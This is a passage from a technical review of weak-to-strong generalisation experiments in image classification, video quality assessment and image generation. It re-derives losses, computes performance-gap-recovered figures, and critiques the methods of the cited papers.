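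The formula turns out to be simpler than it looks. Cross-entropy with a hard label is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to that category, so exp(CE) is just 1/p. If p_max is the student's probability for its own top category and p_w its probability for the supervisor's category, then

b = (1/p_max) / (1/p_max + 1/p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_max)

Since p_w cannot exceed p_max, b cannot exceed 0.5. It is 0.5 when the two models choose the same category, and it is smallest when the student confidently disagrees. If the supervisor's label is "beaver" and the student gives 0.9 to "otter" and 0.05 to "beaver", b is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, so about 95% of the weight falls on the weak label. Guo and colleagues describe the reverse in their text.

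A minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would give b = p_max / (p_w + p_max), which does match the paper's description. The table compares the two versions.

| Student's view of the image | p_max | p_w | b as printed | b with minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Undecided between two categories | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Confidently disagrees | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

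It is unclear which version produced the published results. Guo and colleagues plotted b for CIFAR-100 validation images at four points in training and found that the number of images with a value of 0.5 kept growing. Either version would produce this pattern, because b is 0.5 whenever the models agree, and a student agrees with its supervisor more often as it trains. The paper links to public code, and the sign used there would settle the question. The appendix also lists a "threshold" of 8, 0.25 or 0.5 for some experiments, but the description of the method doesn't include one.

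The sign matters only when the models disagree about an image. When they agree, half of the training target is the weak label's soft probabilities, and the other half gives the shared category a probability of 1. This makes the student more confident about labels that both models support, which are right more often than the rest, so it could help with either sign. When the models disagree, the printed version trains the student to do close to what the supervisor does, while the version with minus signs trains it mostly on its own answers.

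AdaptConf has no α to tune, but it has a temperature T, which flattens the probabilities before the cross-entropies are calculated. This raises the ratio p_w / p_max to the power 1/T. In the otter example, the printed b rises from 0.05 to 0.33 with T = 4, and to 0.41 with T = 8. At high temperatures b approaches 0.5 on every image, so AdaptConf approaches the 2023 loss with α = 0.5. This may partly explain why AdaptConf's accuracy changed less as T varied from 0.1 to 8 than the 2023 loss's accuracy did as α varied from 0.1 to 0.9.

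### Students that also learned from true labels

According to the paper's abstract, the method outperforms fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets. That claim comes from experiments in which the student learned from both the true labels and the weak ones. These experiments test whether a weak model's predictions help a student that already has the true labels, whereas Burns and colleagues asked how well a student could do without true labels.

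On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 categories, adding weak predictions with AdaptConf improved on training with true labels alone in all 11 pairs of supervisor and student, by 0.55 to 2.06 percentage points. On ImageNet, the gain was about 0.7 points for two pairs of convolutional networks and 0.33 points for a pretrained vision transformer.

Plain distillation was less reliable. It trains the student on the supervisor's soft labels without the term for the student's own prediction. When MobileNet-V2 supervised a much stronger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, distillation lowered the student's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, even though the true labels were also available. The 2023 loss raised it to 80.75% and AdaptConf to 80.98%.

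A gain of this kind does not necessarily mean that the supervisor has learned anything useful. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) had already found that weak networks could improve stronger ones trained on true labels. On CIFAR-100, a MobileNet-V2 with 68.38% accuracy raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.87% to 77.28%. They then stopped training another ResNet-18 when its accuracy was only 15.48%, and used it to teach a MobileNet-V2. The student's accuracy still rose by 2.27 points, nearly as much as the 2.67 points gained with a fully trained ResNet-18 as the teacher.

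Yuan and colleagues explain this through label smoothing, a standard technique that makes the true labels slightly less certain. With K categories, it trains the model towards

(1 − α) · true label + α / K

With 100 categories and α = 0.1, the target is 0.901 for the true category and 0.001 for each of the others. This discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy on new images. Distillation combined with true labels has a target of the same form, with the teacher's probabilities in place of 1/K, so even a bad teacher could help by softening the target.

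Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, disputes this account because label smoothing makes a model less confident, whereas distillation from a larger or identical teacher almost always makes the student more confident. Sultan also finds that the effect depends on the relative capacities of teacher and student, so the objection is weaker here, where the teacher is the smaller network. Guo and colleagues already used label smoothing in their ImageNet runs with convolutional networks, and AdaptConf still added 0.7 points, which is a better reason to doubt that smoothing explains everything.

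Further tests of AdaptConf covered few-shot learning, in which a model must recognise new categories from one or a few examples, and datasets in which some labels had been deliberately corrupted. The few-shot gains over the unaided student were mostly about a point or less. In two of the four few-shot tests that used a second, specialised stage of training, the supposedly weak supervisor was more accurate than the unaided student. With corrupted labels, AdaptConf added 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and nothing on the easier CIFAR-10, where the alternatives mostly reduced accuracy.

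### Students that learned from weak labels alone

In seven experiments, the student had only the supervisor's soft labels, as in the original design. Guo and colleagues do not report PGR, so the values below are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Dataset and pair | Supervisor | Distillation | AdaptConf | Ceiling | PGR, distillation | PGR, AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1 to ResNet-32×4 | 72.40% | 77.92% | 78.48% | 79.90% | 74% | 81% |
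| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1 to WRN-40-2 | 72.40% | 76.45% | 76.66% | 77.20% | 84% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2 to VGG-13 | 66.85% | 72.13% | 72.93% | 75.26% | 63% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 74.67% | 80.43% | 48% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V2 to ResNet-32×4 | 74.44% | 78.27% | 79.04% | 79.90% | 70% | 84% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 to ViT-B | 80.36% | 82.32% | 82.51% | 83.53% | 62% | 68% |
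| iNaturalist: ResNet-101 to ViT-B | 67.42% | 71.57% | 71.99% | 75.28% | 53% | 58% |

Every student beat its supervisor but fell short of the ceiling, so without true labels AdaptConf did not surpass ordinary training on the whole dataset. Plain distillation alone recovered about half of the gap or more. On average, the fixed weight of the 2023 loss added 0.36 points of accuracy to plain distillation, and setting the weight separately for each image added another 0.25.

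These PGRs are probably too high. Burns and colleagues had the supervisor label images that it had not trained on, but Guo and colleagues don't mention doing this. If their supervisors labelled their own training images, the labels were more accurate than the test scores suggest. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, note that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images. A small MobileNet-V2 may not get that far, but its accuracy on its training images could still be well above the 66.85% it scores on new ones.

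Other groups have had mixed results with AdaptConf. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried it on three language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its PGR was 32%, compared with 46% for plain fine-tuning and 61% for the 2023 loss. With a better supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdaptConf beat plain fine-tuning on two datasets and lost on the third. In Jeon and colleagues' study, the image-by-image loss also did worse than the 2023 loss, though only slightly.

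Lang and colleagues' own method more directly does what Guo and colleagues describe in words. They use a different dataset with known answers to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, which the method first shifts slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The method had the highest PGR on all three datasets with both supervisors, with values ranging from 15% to 71%. But like the trust functions described earlier, it requires true answers to related questions.

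### Students with nothing to elicit

The five CIFAR-100 students in the table were strong only in the sense that their architectures can learn more from the same data. They started from random weights and had no information about the image classes before training, so the elicitation of a latent ability can't explain why they outperformed their supervisors.

Furlanello and colleagues had shown years earlier that this can happen even when teacher and student are the same size. They trained a network on true labels, then trained a second network of the same design, from a different random start, to match the first one's output probabilities on the same images. They called these students born-again networks. On CIFAR-100, students trained only on the teacher's outputs beat their teachers by 0.8 to 1.3 points at all four sizes of DenseNet, a type of convolutional network. The gains were smaller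 when the students also trained on the true labels.

A teacher's probabilities can reflect which categories resemble each other. For example, a teacher that gives "otter" 0.8 may give "beaver" 0.1 and "bus" almost nothing. To test whether the students' gains depend on this information, the researchers shuffled the probabilities of every category except the teacher's top one. The students still beat their teachers in all four cases, though mostly by less, so the resemblances cannot fully explain the gains.

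Furlanello and colleagues also tried weaker teachers. A DenseNet trained on true labels had an error rate of 17.69%. When its teacher was a small Wide-ResNet with an error rate of 30.05%, the DenseNet's error rate was 24.93%, well below the teacher's but well above what it achieved with true labels. With the best Wide-ResNet as teacher, which had an error rate of 19.08%, the DenseNet reached 16.79%, better than with true labels. This was weak-to-strong generalisation in 2018, though not under that name, but they do not make clear whether these students also used true labels.

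Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. They trained a classifier on ImageNet's true labels and had it label images from a collection of 300 million, whose existing labels they ignored. They discarded the images on which it was least confident and balanced the categories. They then trained a larger network on both these labels and the true ImageNet labels. This network became the teacher for the next round, and they completed three rounds in total.

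The teacher labelled clean images with its whole network active, while the student had to give the same answers for distorted images with random parts of its own network switched off. This trained the student to ignore differences that should not affect the answer. The final model was right on 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images, up from 85.0% for the first teacher. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of that gain to the larger architecture and 2.9 to the training method. When they used the same architecture for teacher and student and ran only one round, the gain was still around 0.8 points.

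PGR would be of little use here. A model of the final size trained only on ImageNet's true labels scored 85.5%. Using that score as the ceiling would give a PGR of 680%. The student exceeded this ceiling because it had learned from tens of millions of additional images.

The two experiments with ViT-B match the original idea better, because the student already has knowledge that the weak labels could elicit. Guo and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, where it learned to fill in hidden parts of each image. They then fine-tuned the whole network on the weak labels with the usual procedure. Burns and colleagues had not tried fine-tuning the whole network with their image students. The student still beat its supervisor on both datasets. However, there was no run from random weights on the same labels, so it is impossible to tell how much of the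 gain came from pretraining.

### Class prototypes in CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions, has much more to elicit. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption match and different when they don't. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, by comparing an image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

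Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, use these phrases as the starting point for a method called class prototype learning, or CPL. Each category i has a prototype C_i, a list of numbers that initially equals CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. The student's score for the category is the cosine similarity between the prototype and the image's features r:

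score_i = (C_i · r) / (‖C_i‖ ‖r‖)

A softmax with a temperature turns the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts the prototypes, but not CLIP itself, to reduce an ordinary distillation loss, the KL divergence between the weak supervisor's probabilities and the student's. Unlike a linear probe, the classifier starts from what CLIP has already learned about the categories and uses only the direction of the features, not their size.

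The researchers used DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, and treated each style as a separate task. They trained the supervisor, a smaller vision model, on a style's training images with true labels. The supervisor then labelled 80% of the images in the original test set, and the researchers kept the other 20% for testing. They trained the student on four-fifths of the weakly labelled images and used the rest for tuning. The supervisor had not trained on any of the images it labelled, so this design is closer to the original experiment than Guo and colleagues' design.

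The table gives the accuracy of CPL and of two of the alternatives, which both use a linear probe on CLIP's features. The averages for the supervisor and the ceiling are calculated from the individual scores.

| Style | Supervisor | Distillation | AdaptConf | CPL | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 35.8% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
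| Paintings | 67.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| Quick drawings | 46.7% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| Average | 58.5% | 61.1% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The reported improvement of 3.67% is the percentage-point difference between CPL's average and that of distillation with a linear probe, the best of eight alternatives. By PGR calculated from the averages, CPL recovered about 78% of the gap and distillation about 32%. The two share a loss, so the improvement must come from the prototypes. The improvement was largest on infographics, where the supervisor was right less than a third of the time. CPL did slightly worse than distillation on quick drawings, which Li and colleagues think differ greatly from CLIP's training images.

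AdaptConf recovered about 28%, a little less than plain distillation. It did much better than the 2023 loss, which averaged 54.0% with a linear probe, below the supervisor's average. Both losses did better on OfficeHome, a smaller dataset of everyday objects. When the researchers tuned the text prompt there instead of a linear probe, AdaptConf averaged 73.2%, the 2023 loss 72.4% and distillation 71.0%. CPL was still ahead, with 75.4%.

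Li and colleagues also trained students on clip art with five supervisors, whose accuracy ranged from 51.3% to 69.5%. The CPL students scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. The calculated PGR was about 90% with the worst supervisor and 63% with the best, whereas Liu and Alahi had found that PGR fell as supervisors got worse. A student that scores almost the same whatever its supervisor's accuracy probably gets most of its score from what it already knew. CLIP's accuracy before this training would show how much the weak labels added, but the paper's results tables do not include it.

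## Weak supervision for judging video quality

Video quality depends on how good a clip looks to people, so it has no single correct answer, unlike a picture's category in image classification. Researchers measure it by asking a panel of people to rate a clip and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score. A video quality model predicts that score, usually without access to an undamaged original. Video platforms can use such models to filter out bad uploads or decide how heavily to compress a video.

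Cao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, trained a strong model on the scores of existing, weaker models, without collecting any new human ratings. Their main measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the model's ordering of n videos with the panel's:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a video's two ranks. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers it from 1 to 0.9. The scale of the scores doesn't affect it.

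### Why human ratings transfer badly

All the weak models in this study had been trained on LSVQ, a dataset that Ying, Mandal and colleagues (2020) describe in *Patch-VQ*. It contains about 39,000 short clips from public video collections, and online workers gave each clip about 35 ratings from 0 to 100. The researchers rejected more than 1,000 raters for problems such as slow connections or inconsistent answers. Collecting this many ratings for every new kind of video would be very expensive.

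New kinds of video have faults that older kinds don't. Sun, Wen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analysis of Video Quality Datasets via Design of Minimalistic Video Quality Models* that video game footage has sharper edges and less noise than camera footage, but may lose detail in grass and water or have unnatural shadows. Training on camera footage alone does not teach a model to detect these faults.

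Sun and colleagues also found that a model can do well on most datasets while largely ignoring motion. They built simple quality models with and without a component that analyses motion. On a dataset of live broadcasts, where stalling is common, the component raised the linear correlation with human scores from 0.706 to 0.881. On LSVQ, the correlation rose only from 0.833 to 0.862, because faults in individual frames mostly determine the ratings there or coincide with faults in motion.

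The model MinimalisticVQA (VII) uses only still frames. After training on LSVQ, it has a rank correlation of 0.861 on LSVQ's own test clips, but only 0.061 on a benchmark in which the frame rate varies, which is hardly better than guessing.

### One supervisor at a time

Cao and colleagues began with a basic form of weak-to-strong training. They trained a separate student on the scores from each of five supervisors, one of which was the still-frame model above. Each student was LLaVA-OneVision, an image-and-text model of about 8 billion parameters, with an added network for motion.

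The researchers gathered 3 million videos from YouTube, TikTok, Youku and Bilibili and selected 200,000 that varied widely in properties such as blur, contrast and movement. They trained one set of students on all 200,000 and another on a random 27,000, to match the size of LSVQ's training set. They tested the students on five benchmarks of ordinary user videos, similar to LSVQ, and on five less familiar ones: two of video games and one each of varying frame rates, compressed 4K video and short-form video.

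The table gives rank correlations, weighted by the number of videos in each benchmark.

| Supervisor | Parameters (millions) | Familiar: supervisor | Familiar: student, 27,000 videos | Unfamiliar: supervisor | Unfamiliar: student, 27,000 videos | Unfamiliar: student, 200,000 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinimalisticVQA (VII) | 87 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.536 |
| MinimalisticVQA (IX) | 122 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.591 |
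| FAST-VQA | 30 | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.550 |
| DOVER | 58 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.519 | 0.549 | 0.554 |
| Q-Align | 8,205 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The paper reports an average drop of 0.15% on familiar benchmarks and an average gain of 6.05% on unfamiliar ones. Both figures match the published scores. They are relative changes for the students trained on 27,000 videos, averaged over rank and linear correlation. The average rank correlation on unfamiliar videos rose from 0.525 to 0.553.

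Most of this gain came from two benchmarks. The students averaged 0.42 on the one with varying frame rates, compared with 0.28 for their supervisors, and 0.42 on the one with compressed 4K video, compared with 0.37. On the two gaming benchmarks, the averages rose by only about 0.002. The student did worse than its supervisor in 8 of the 25 combinations of supervisor and unfamiliar benchmark.

The still-frame model's student reached a correlation of 0.355 on the frame-rate benchmark, compared with its supervisor's 0.061. The student had information about motion that its supervisor lacked, and apparently learned to use it from labels based only on still frames. With a larger training set of 200,000 videos, the student's correlation on this benchmark fell to 0.318, and two of the other four students also got worse. The students that got worse may have begun to fit their supervisors' errors more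 closely, as the language models of 2023 did late in training.

"Weak" describes some of these supervisors only loosely. According to the paper's supplement, Q-Align is slightly larger than the student, so their difference in ability must come from their designs and earlier training. As in the original experimental design, though, the supervisors labelled videos they had not trained on.

The same student trained on LSVQ's human ratings scored 0.851 on familiar benchmarks and 0.577 on unfamiliar ones. If these scores are the ceiling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) on unfamiliar videos was 0.29 for the still-frame model's student, 0.52 for DOVER's student and 0.63 for FAST-VQA's, with 27,000 videos each. The PGR for MinimalisticVQA (IX)'s student was about 2.7, but the ceiling was only 0.003 above that supervisor's score.

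The student trained on human ratings is also an imperfect ceiling, because it learned from different videos than the students trained on weak labels. Two students trained on 27,000 weak labels did better than it on unfamiliar videos. The weakly labelled web videos were chosen for variety and included some gaming and high-resolution content, so the choice of videos may explain this result better than the labels do.

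### From scores to rankings

Several supervisors can be combined, but their scores may not be comparable. Suppose one supervisor scores clips from 0 to 100 and gives a harbour clip 70 and a concert clip 60. Another scores them from 1 to 5 and gives them 3.0 and 2.8, which become 50 and 45 when rescaled to 0–100. If the student is trained on the second supervisor's score for the harbour (50) and the first's score for the concert (60), it learns that the concert looks better, although both supervisors scored the harbour higher. Asking each supervisor to compare the two clips avoids this problem, because both would label the harbour as better.

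Human ratings have a similar problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018), Sinno and Bovik had a new panel rate four videos from an older study. The new scores put the videos in almost the same order as the old ones, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but differed from them by an average of 8.5 points. They think this was because the other videos in the new study covered a wider range of quality. With only four videos, the difference was not statistically significant.

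Cao and colleagues therefore trained the student to compare two videos and describe the second as "superior", "better", "similar", "worse" or "inferior" to the first. To get the labels, they averaged the five supervisors' scores for each video and calculated the variance. If Δ is the second video's average minus the first's, and σ² is the variance of the supervisors' scores for a video, the threshold is

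σ_Δ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The two videos are "similar" if Δ is between −σ_Δ and σ_Δ. The second is "better" if Δ is between one and two times σ_Δ, and "superior" if Δ is larger. The same thresholds apply in reverse when Δ is negative. In one published example, the supervisors gave the first video 58.6, 57.4, 64.3, 57.1 and 59.5, and the second 60.3, 64.8, 64.6, 60.8 and 71.7. The averages are 59.4 and 64.4, so Δ is 5.0. This is just above the σ_Δ of 4.8, so the label is "better".

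This formula still requires scores on a common scale. If one supervisor gives the harbour 70 and the concert 60, and the other gives them 50 and 45, Δ is 7.5 and σ_Δ is 12.5, so the label would be "similar" even though both supervisors score the harbour higher. The researchers avoid this by first passing each supervisor's scores through an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to the human ratings of LSVQ's test clips. The curve preserves each supervisor's ordering, but fitting it this way means that human ratings from a benchmark helped to set the training labels.

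Because the student is trained on pairs, it scores a single video by comparing it with five fixed "anchor" videos and converting each answer into a probability that the video is preferred. A statistical model then finds the score that best fits these probabilities, assuming that the larger the gap between two videos' scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one.

### Pairs with a known order

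Rankings can also come from a source that has no quality scores. Cao and colleagues damaged videos to different degrees with blur, noise, lower resolution, changes in brightness, shaking, dropped frames or compression. They then paired versions of the same video and labelled the less damaged one as better. These made up half of the 500,000 pairs used in the first round of training.

The researchers call the programs that do this "heterogeneous teachers", but the programs are not weak supervisors in the original sense. Their labels are based on what was done to the video, and most are probably correct. Some may be wrong, since brightening an underexposed clip could improve it, and the mildest blur is likely to be invisible. The student also cannot learn from these pairs how to compare different scenes. Ying and colleagues note that the same amount of damage can affect the quality of two videos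 very differently.

### Students as supervisors

Once a student outperforms its supervisors, it can label the data for another student. Cao and colleagues did this twice, each time adding 100,000 video pairs and focusing on difficult ones. They chose pairs of artificially damaged videos that the current student had ranked wrongly. They also chose pairs of ordinary videos to which a supervisor gave similar scores but the student gave very different ones, or the reverse. They then labelled the ordinary videos using the student's scores instead of the original supervisors' scores.

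The table shows how rank correlation changed as the researchers added each part of the method. The first row gives the result for the best student from the plain version.

| Training | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gaming (LIVE-YT-Gaming) | Varying frame rates | Compressed 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.849 | 0.591 | 0.687 | 0.383 | 0.459 |
| Five supervisors, as rankings | 0.856 | 0.602 | 0.688 | 0.456 | 0.455 |
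| + artificially damaged pairs | 0.858 | 0.650 | 0.697 | 0.481 | 0.552 |
| + confidence loss | 0.857 | 0.672 | 0.708 | 0.523 | 0.579 |
| + second round | 0.860 | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.657 |
| + third round | 0.865 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.698 |

Combining the supervisors contributed only 0.011 of the total 0.154 gain on unfamiliar videos, and that step also changed the training from scores to pairs. The artificially damaged pairs added 0.048, and the two extra rounds together added 0.073. As expected, the damaged pairs helped most with compressed 4K video, because compression was one of the types of damage used. That benchmark was therefore less unfamiliar to the student than to its original supervisors.

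The confidence loss differs from the 2023 version. It penalises the entropy H of the student's predictions, which is high when the student is unsure, and gives this penalty a weight of

exp(H/T) / (exp(H/T) + exp(CE/T))

where CE is the cross-entropy with the weak label and T is a temperature that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 early in training. (The weight also starts at zero and rises to this value over the first tenth of training.) According to the paper, the loss reinforces the student's confident predictions, particularly when they differ from the weak labels. As printed, the formula does the opposite, much like AdaptConf's. If the student confidently disagrees, with H = 0.4 and CE = 3, the penalty gets only about 0.5% of the weight even at T = 0.5, and the weak label gets the rest. The loss still helped on unfamiliar videos, perhaps by making the student more decisive when it already agreed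 with the label.

In a further test, the second round helped only when it added difficult pairs relabelled by the student. These raised the correlation on unfamiliar videos from 0.672 after the first round to 0.722. Randomly chosen pairs relabelled by the student left it about the same, at 0.669, and difficult pairs with the original supervisors' labels lowered it to 0.657. This suggests that when the student and its supervisors disagreed strongly, the student was more often right.

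The full method improved more than one student model. On unfamiliar videos, Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.599 to 0.715 and InternVL3 from 0.582 to 0.700. The main results are for the best of the candidate models, which may make them slightly optimistic.

The same group had already presented the rankings and repeated rounds in *Breaking Annotation Barriers* (2025), where it called the approach self-supervised learning. The plain version with a single supervisor is much closer to Burns and colleagues' experiment than the full method.

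### Human opinion as the ceiling

According to the survey *Video Quality Assessment* (2024), ratings from a large enough panel are the most reliable measure of video quality. A student model may predict a panel's average rating better than any one rater does, but it can't be more correct than people in general, because there is no other standard to judge it by. The experiment therefore tests whether supervision from weaker models can bring a model closer to human judgement, not whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

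The panel's average is uncertain. When Ying and colleagues split LSVQ's raters into two random halves, the halves' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. A model can score higher than this because each half is noisier than the full panel. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full panel's reliability is about 2 × 0.86 / 1.86 = 0.92. A model that perfectly predicted the average of an unlimited panel should have a correlation of about √0.92, or 0.96, with the actual panel's average. The final student scored 0.893 on the main LSVQ test set and the best supervisor 0.886, so there was probably room for improvement. The limit varies between datasets. In *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed video, the correlation between the two halves was 0.992.

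### Errors that all the supervisors share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between supervisors. Suppose each supervisor's error is c + e, where c is common to all five and e is independent for each. The variance of the average's error is then

Var(c) + Var(e) / 5

More supervisors would shrink the second term but not the first. All five supervisors learned from the same human ratings of the same videos, so c may be large. Converting scores to rankings does not remove it. If all five prefer the wrong video by a similar margin, σ_Δ is small and the label may be "superior" instead of "better", so the student learns the mistake as a clear-cut case. RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each supervisor, has a similar weakness.

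Selecting difficult pairs helps only if the student doesn't make the same mistake as its supervisors. If it does, all the models agree, and an ordinary pair of videos won't be identified as difficult. An artificially damaged pair can still expose the mistake, because its label doesn't depend on any model's predictions. On compressed 4K video, five supervisors were no better than one, but adding damaged pairs raised the correlation from 0.455 to 0.552.

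There were no such pairs for faults in how a game renders grass or shadows, and on LIVE-YT-Gaming the full method raised the correlation only from 0.687 to 0.723. *VQAThinker* (2026), which the same group trained by reinforcement learning on quality scores, reached 0.767 there. It also scored higher on the other gaming benchmark (0.856 against 0.799), although its average over all the unfamiliar videos was much lower, at 0.615.

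## Training a strong image generator on a weaker generator's pictures

The weak labels for an image generator are whole pictures, rather than the categories or scores used to train a classifier or a video quality model. A weaker generator produces an image for each prompt, and the stronger one trains on that image as if it were the right answer. *SELMA* (Li, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two versions of Stable Diffusion.

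The test is a small part of the SELMA paper. SELMA is mainly a method for making a generator follow its prompts more faithfully, so that it doesn't leave out an object or draw four dogs instead of three. In most of the experiments, the generator learned from its own pictures.

### How SELMA works

A language model writes the prompts. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a short description of a skill and three example prompts, and asked for more of the same kind. New prompts joined the pool from which they took later examples, unless they closely resembled a prompt already there. In this way they collected 1,000 prompts in the style of each of five datasets:

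- COCO has short captions of everyday scenes.
- Localized Narratives has descriptions as long as a paragraph.
- DiffusionDB has detailed prompts by users of image generators.
- CountBench has captions that state how many objects there are.
- Whoops has scenes that defy common sense, such as a winged cat above a field of doughnuts.

An image generator then produces one picture for each prompt, with a guidance weight of 7.5. This gives 1,000 prompt-picture pairs for each skill.

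The next stage fine-tunes the student on each set of pairs separately, using LoRA. Each affected weight matrix W becomes

W + B · A

where W stays fixed and training adjusts only B and A, which are much thinner matrices. In SELMA, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows. Training takes 5,000 steps with 64 pictures in each, so the student sees every picture about 300 times.

Finally, the researchers average the five A matrices and the five B matrices to produce a single LoRA for all five skills. They found this works better than training one LoRA on all the data. When Stable Diffusion v2 (SD v2) learned from its own pictures, the merged version scored 77.7% on DSG, a test of prompt-following. A single LoRA trained on all 5,000 pairs scored 74.4%, and the original model scored 70.3%.

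### SD v2 as the weak supervisor

For the weak-to-strong test, Li and colleagues trained SDXL, a larger and stronger version of Stable Diffusion, on pictures generated by SD v2. They scored the results on two tests of prompt-following, DSG (1,060 prompts) and TIFA (4,081 prompts). In both, a language model turns each prompt into questions, such as whether there is a dog in the picture, and a second model answers them from the generated image. The score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt. They also calculated three preference scores for the DSG prompts.

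| Model | DSG | TIFA | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v2 (the weak supervisor) | 70.3 | 79.2 | 20.8 | 0.17 | 24.0 |
| SDXL, untouched | 73.3 | 83.5 | 21.6 | 0.70 | 26.2 |
| SDXL, trained on SD v2's pictures | 81.3 | 83.8 | 21.5 | 0.78 | 28.8 |
| SDXL, trained on its own pictures | 80.2 | 85.6 | 22.0 | 1.09 | 29.9 |

On DSG, SDXL gained 8.0 points from training on SD v2's pictures and 6.9 from training on its own, so the weaker generator's pictures seem to have been better training data by this measure. On the other four measures, SDXL did better when trained on its own pictures. Training on SD v2's pictures produced about 70% of the self-training gain on HPS, 21% on ImageReward and 14% on TIFA, and left SDXL slightly worse than before on PickScore. Li and colleagues conclude that the weaker model's pictures improved both faithfulness and human preference, which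 is true of four of the five scores.

The untouched SDXL already beat the supervisor on all five measures, so the student's win over the supervisor means little. The student's gain over the untouched SDXL is more informative. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is undefined because no SDXL was trained on true images to provide a ceiling.

### Other explanations for the gain

Both fine-tuned versions of SDXL had an advantage on DSG that they lacked on the other tests. During training, the researchers tested the model on DSG every 1,000 steps and kept the version that scored best. Their training prompts also imitate five of the ten sources of DSG's prompts, although they excluded the test prompts themselves. The original SDXL did not benefit from either, so part of the 8-point gain may come from the selection.

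Another possible explanation is the language model, which had no counterpart in the original experiment. GPT-3.5 determined which objects, numbers and relationships the student was trained on, and it handles language much better than either image generator. To test how much this mattered, the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3. The table shows SDXL's DSG scores after training.

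| Prompt writer | SD v2's pictures | SDXL's own pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA 3 | 78.0 | 78.6 |

When LLaMA 3 wrote the prompts, SD v2's pictures were no longer better than SDXL's own. Changing the prompt writer changed the score by 3.3 points with SD v2's pictures and 1.6 points with SDXL's, while changing the image generator changed it by about a point or less. SDXL still gained 4.7 points from the weaker prompt writer and weaker generator together. But the small lead of SD v2's pictures on DSG could easily be noise.

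Another experiment compared generated pairs with the pairs in the five datasets. It used SD v2 as the student, with the LoRAs merged as before.

| Prompts | Pictures | DSG |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 70.3 |
| From the datasets | From the datasets | 76.8 |
| From the datasets | Drawn by SD v2 | 77.4 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Drawn by SD v2 | 77.7 |

SDXL made most of the gain without GPT-3.5 or SD v2's pictures. Almost any well-matched pairs in these styles seem to be enough, as one would expect if training mainly elicits an ability the generator already has. A ceiling for SDXL would also be hard to define, because the datasets' own pictures gave the lowest score of the three. Some of those pictures, the ones from DiffusionDB and Whoops, were themselves made by AI generators.

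SD v2 is also better than SDXL at some skills. Before any training, it scored 69.3% on DSG's counting questions, compared with 59.8% for SDXL, and it was ahead on five of the 12 skills in the published breakdown. On TIFA it was ahead on only one of 12. SDXL was therefore learning some skills from a better model, which may be one reason why SD v2's pictures helped so much more on DSG than on TIFA. However, a better teacher wasn't essential, as SDXL's counting score rose to 73.0% when it learned from its own pictures.

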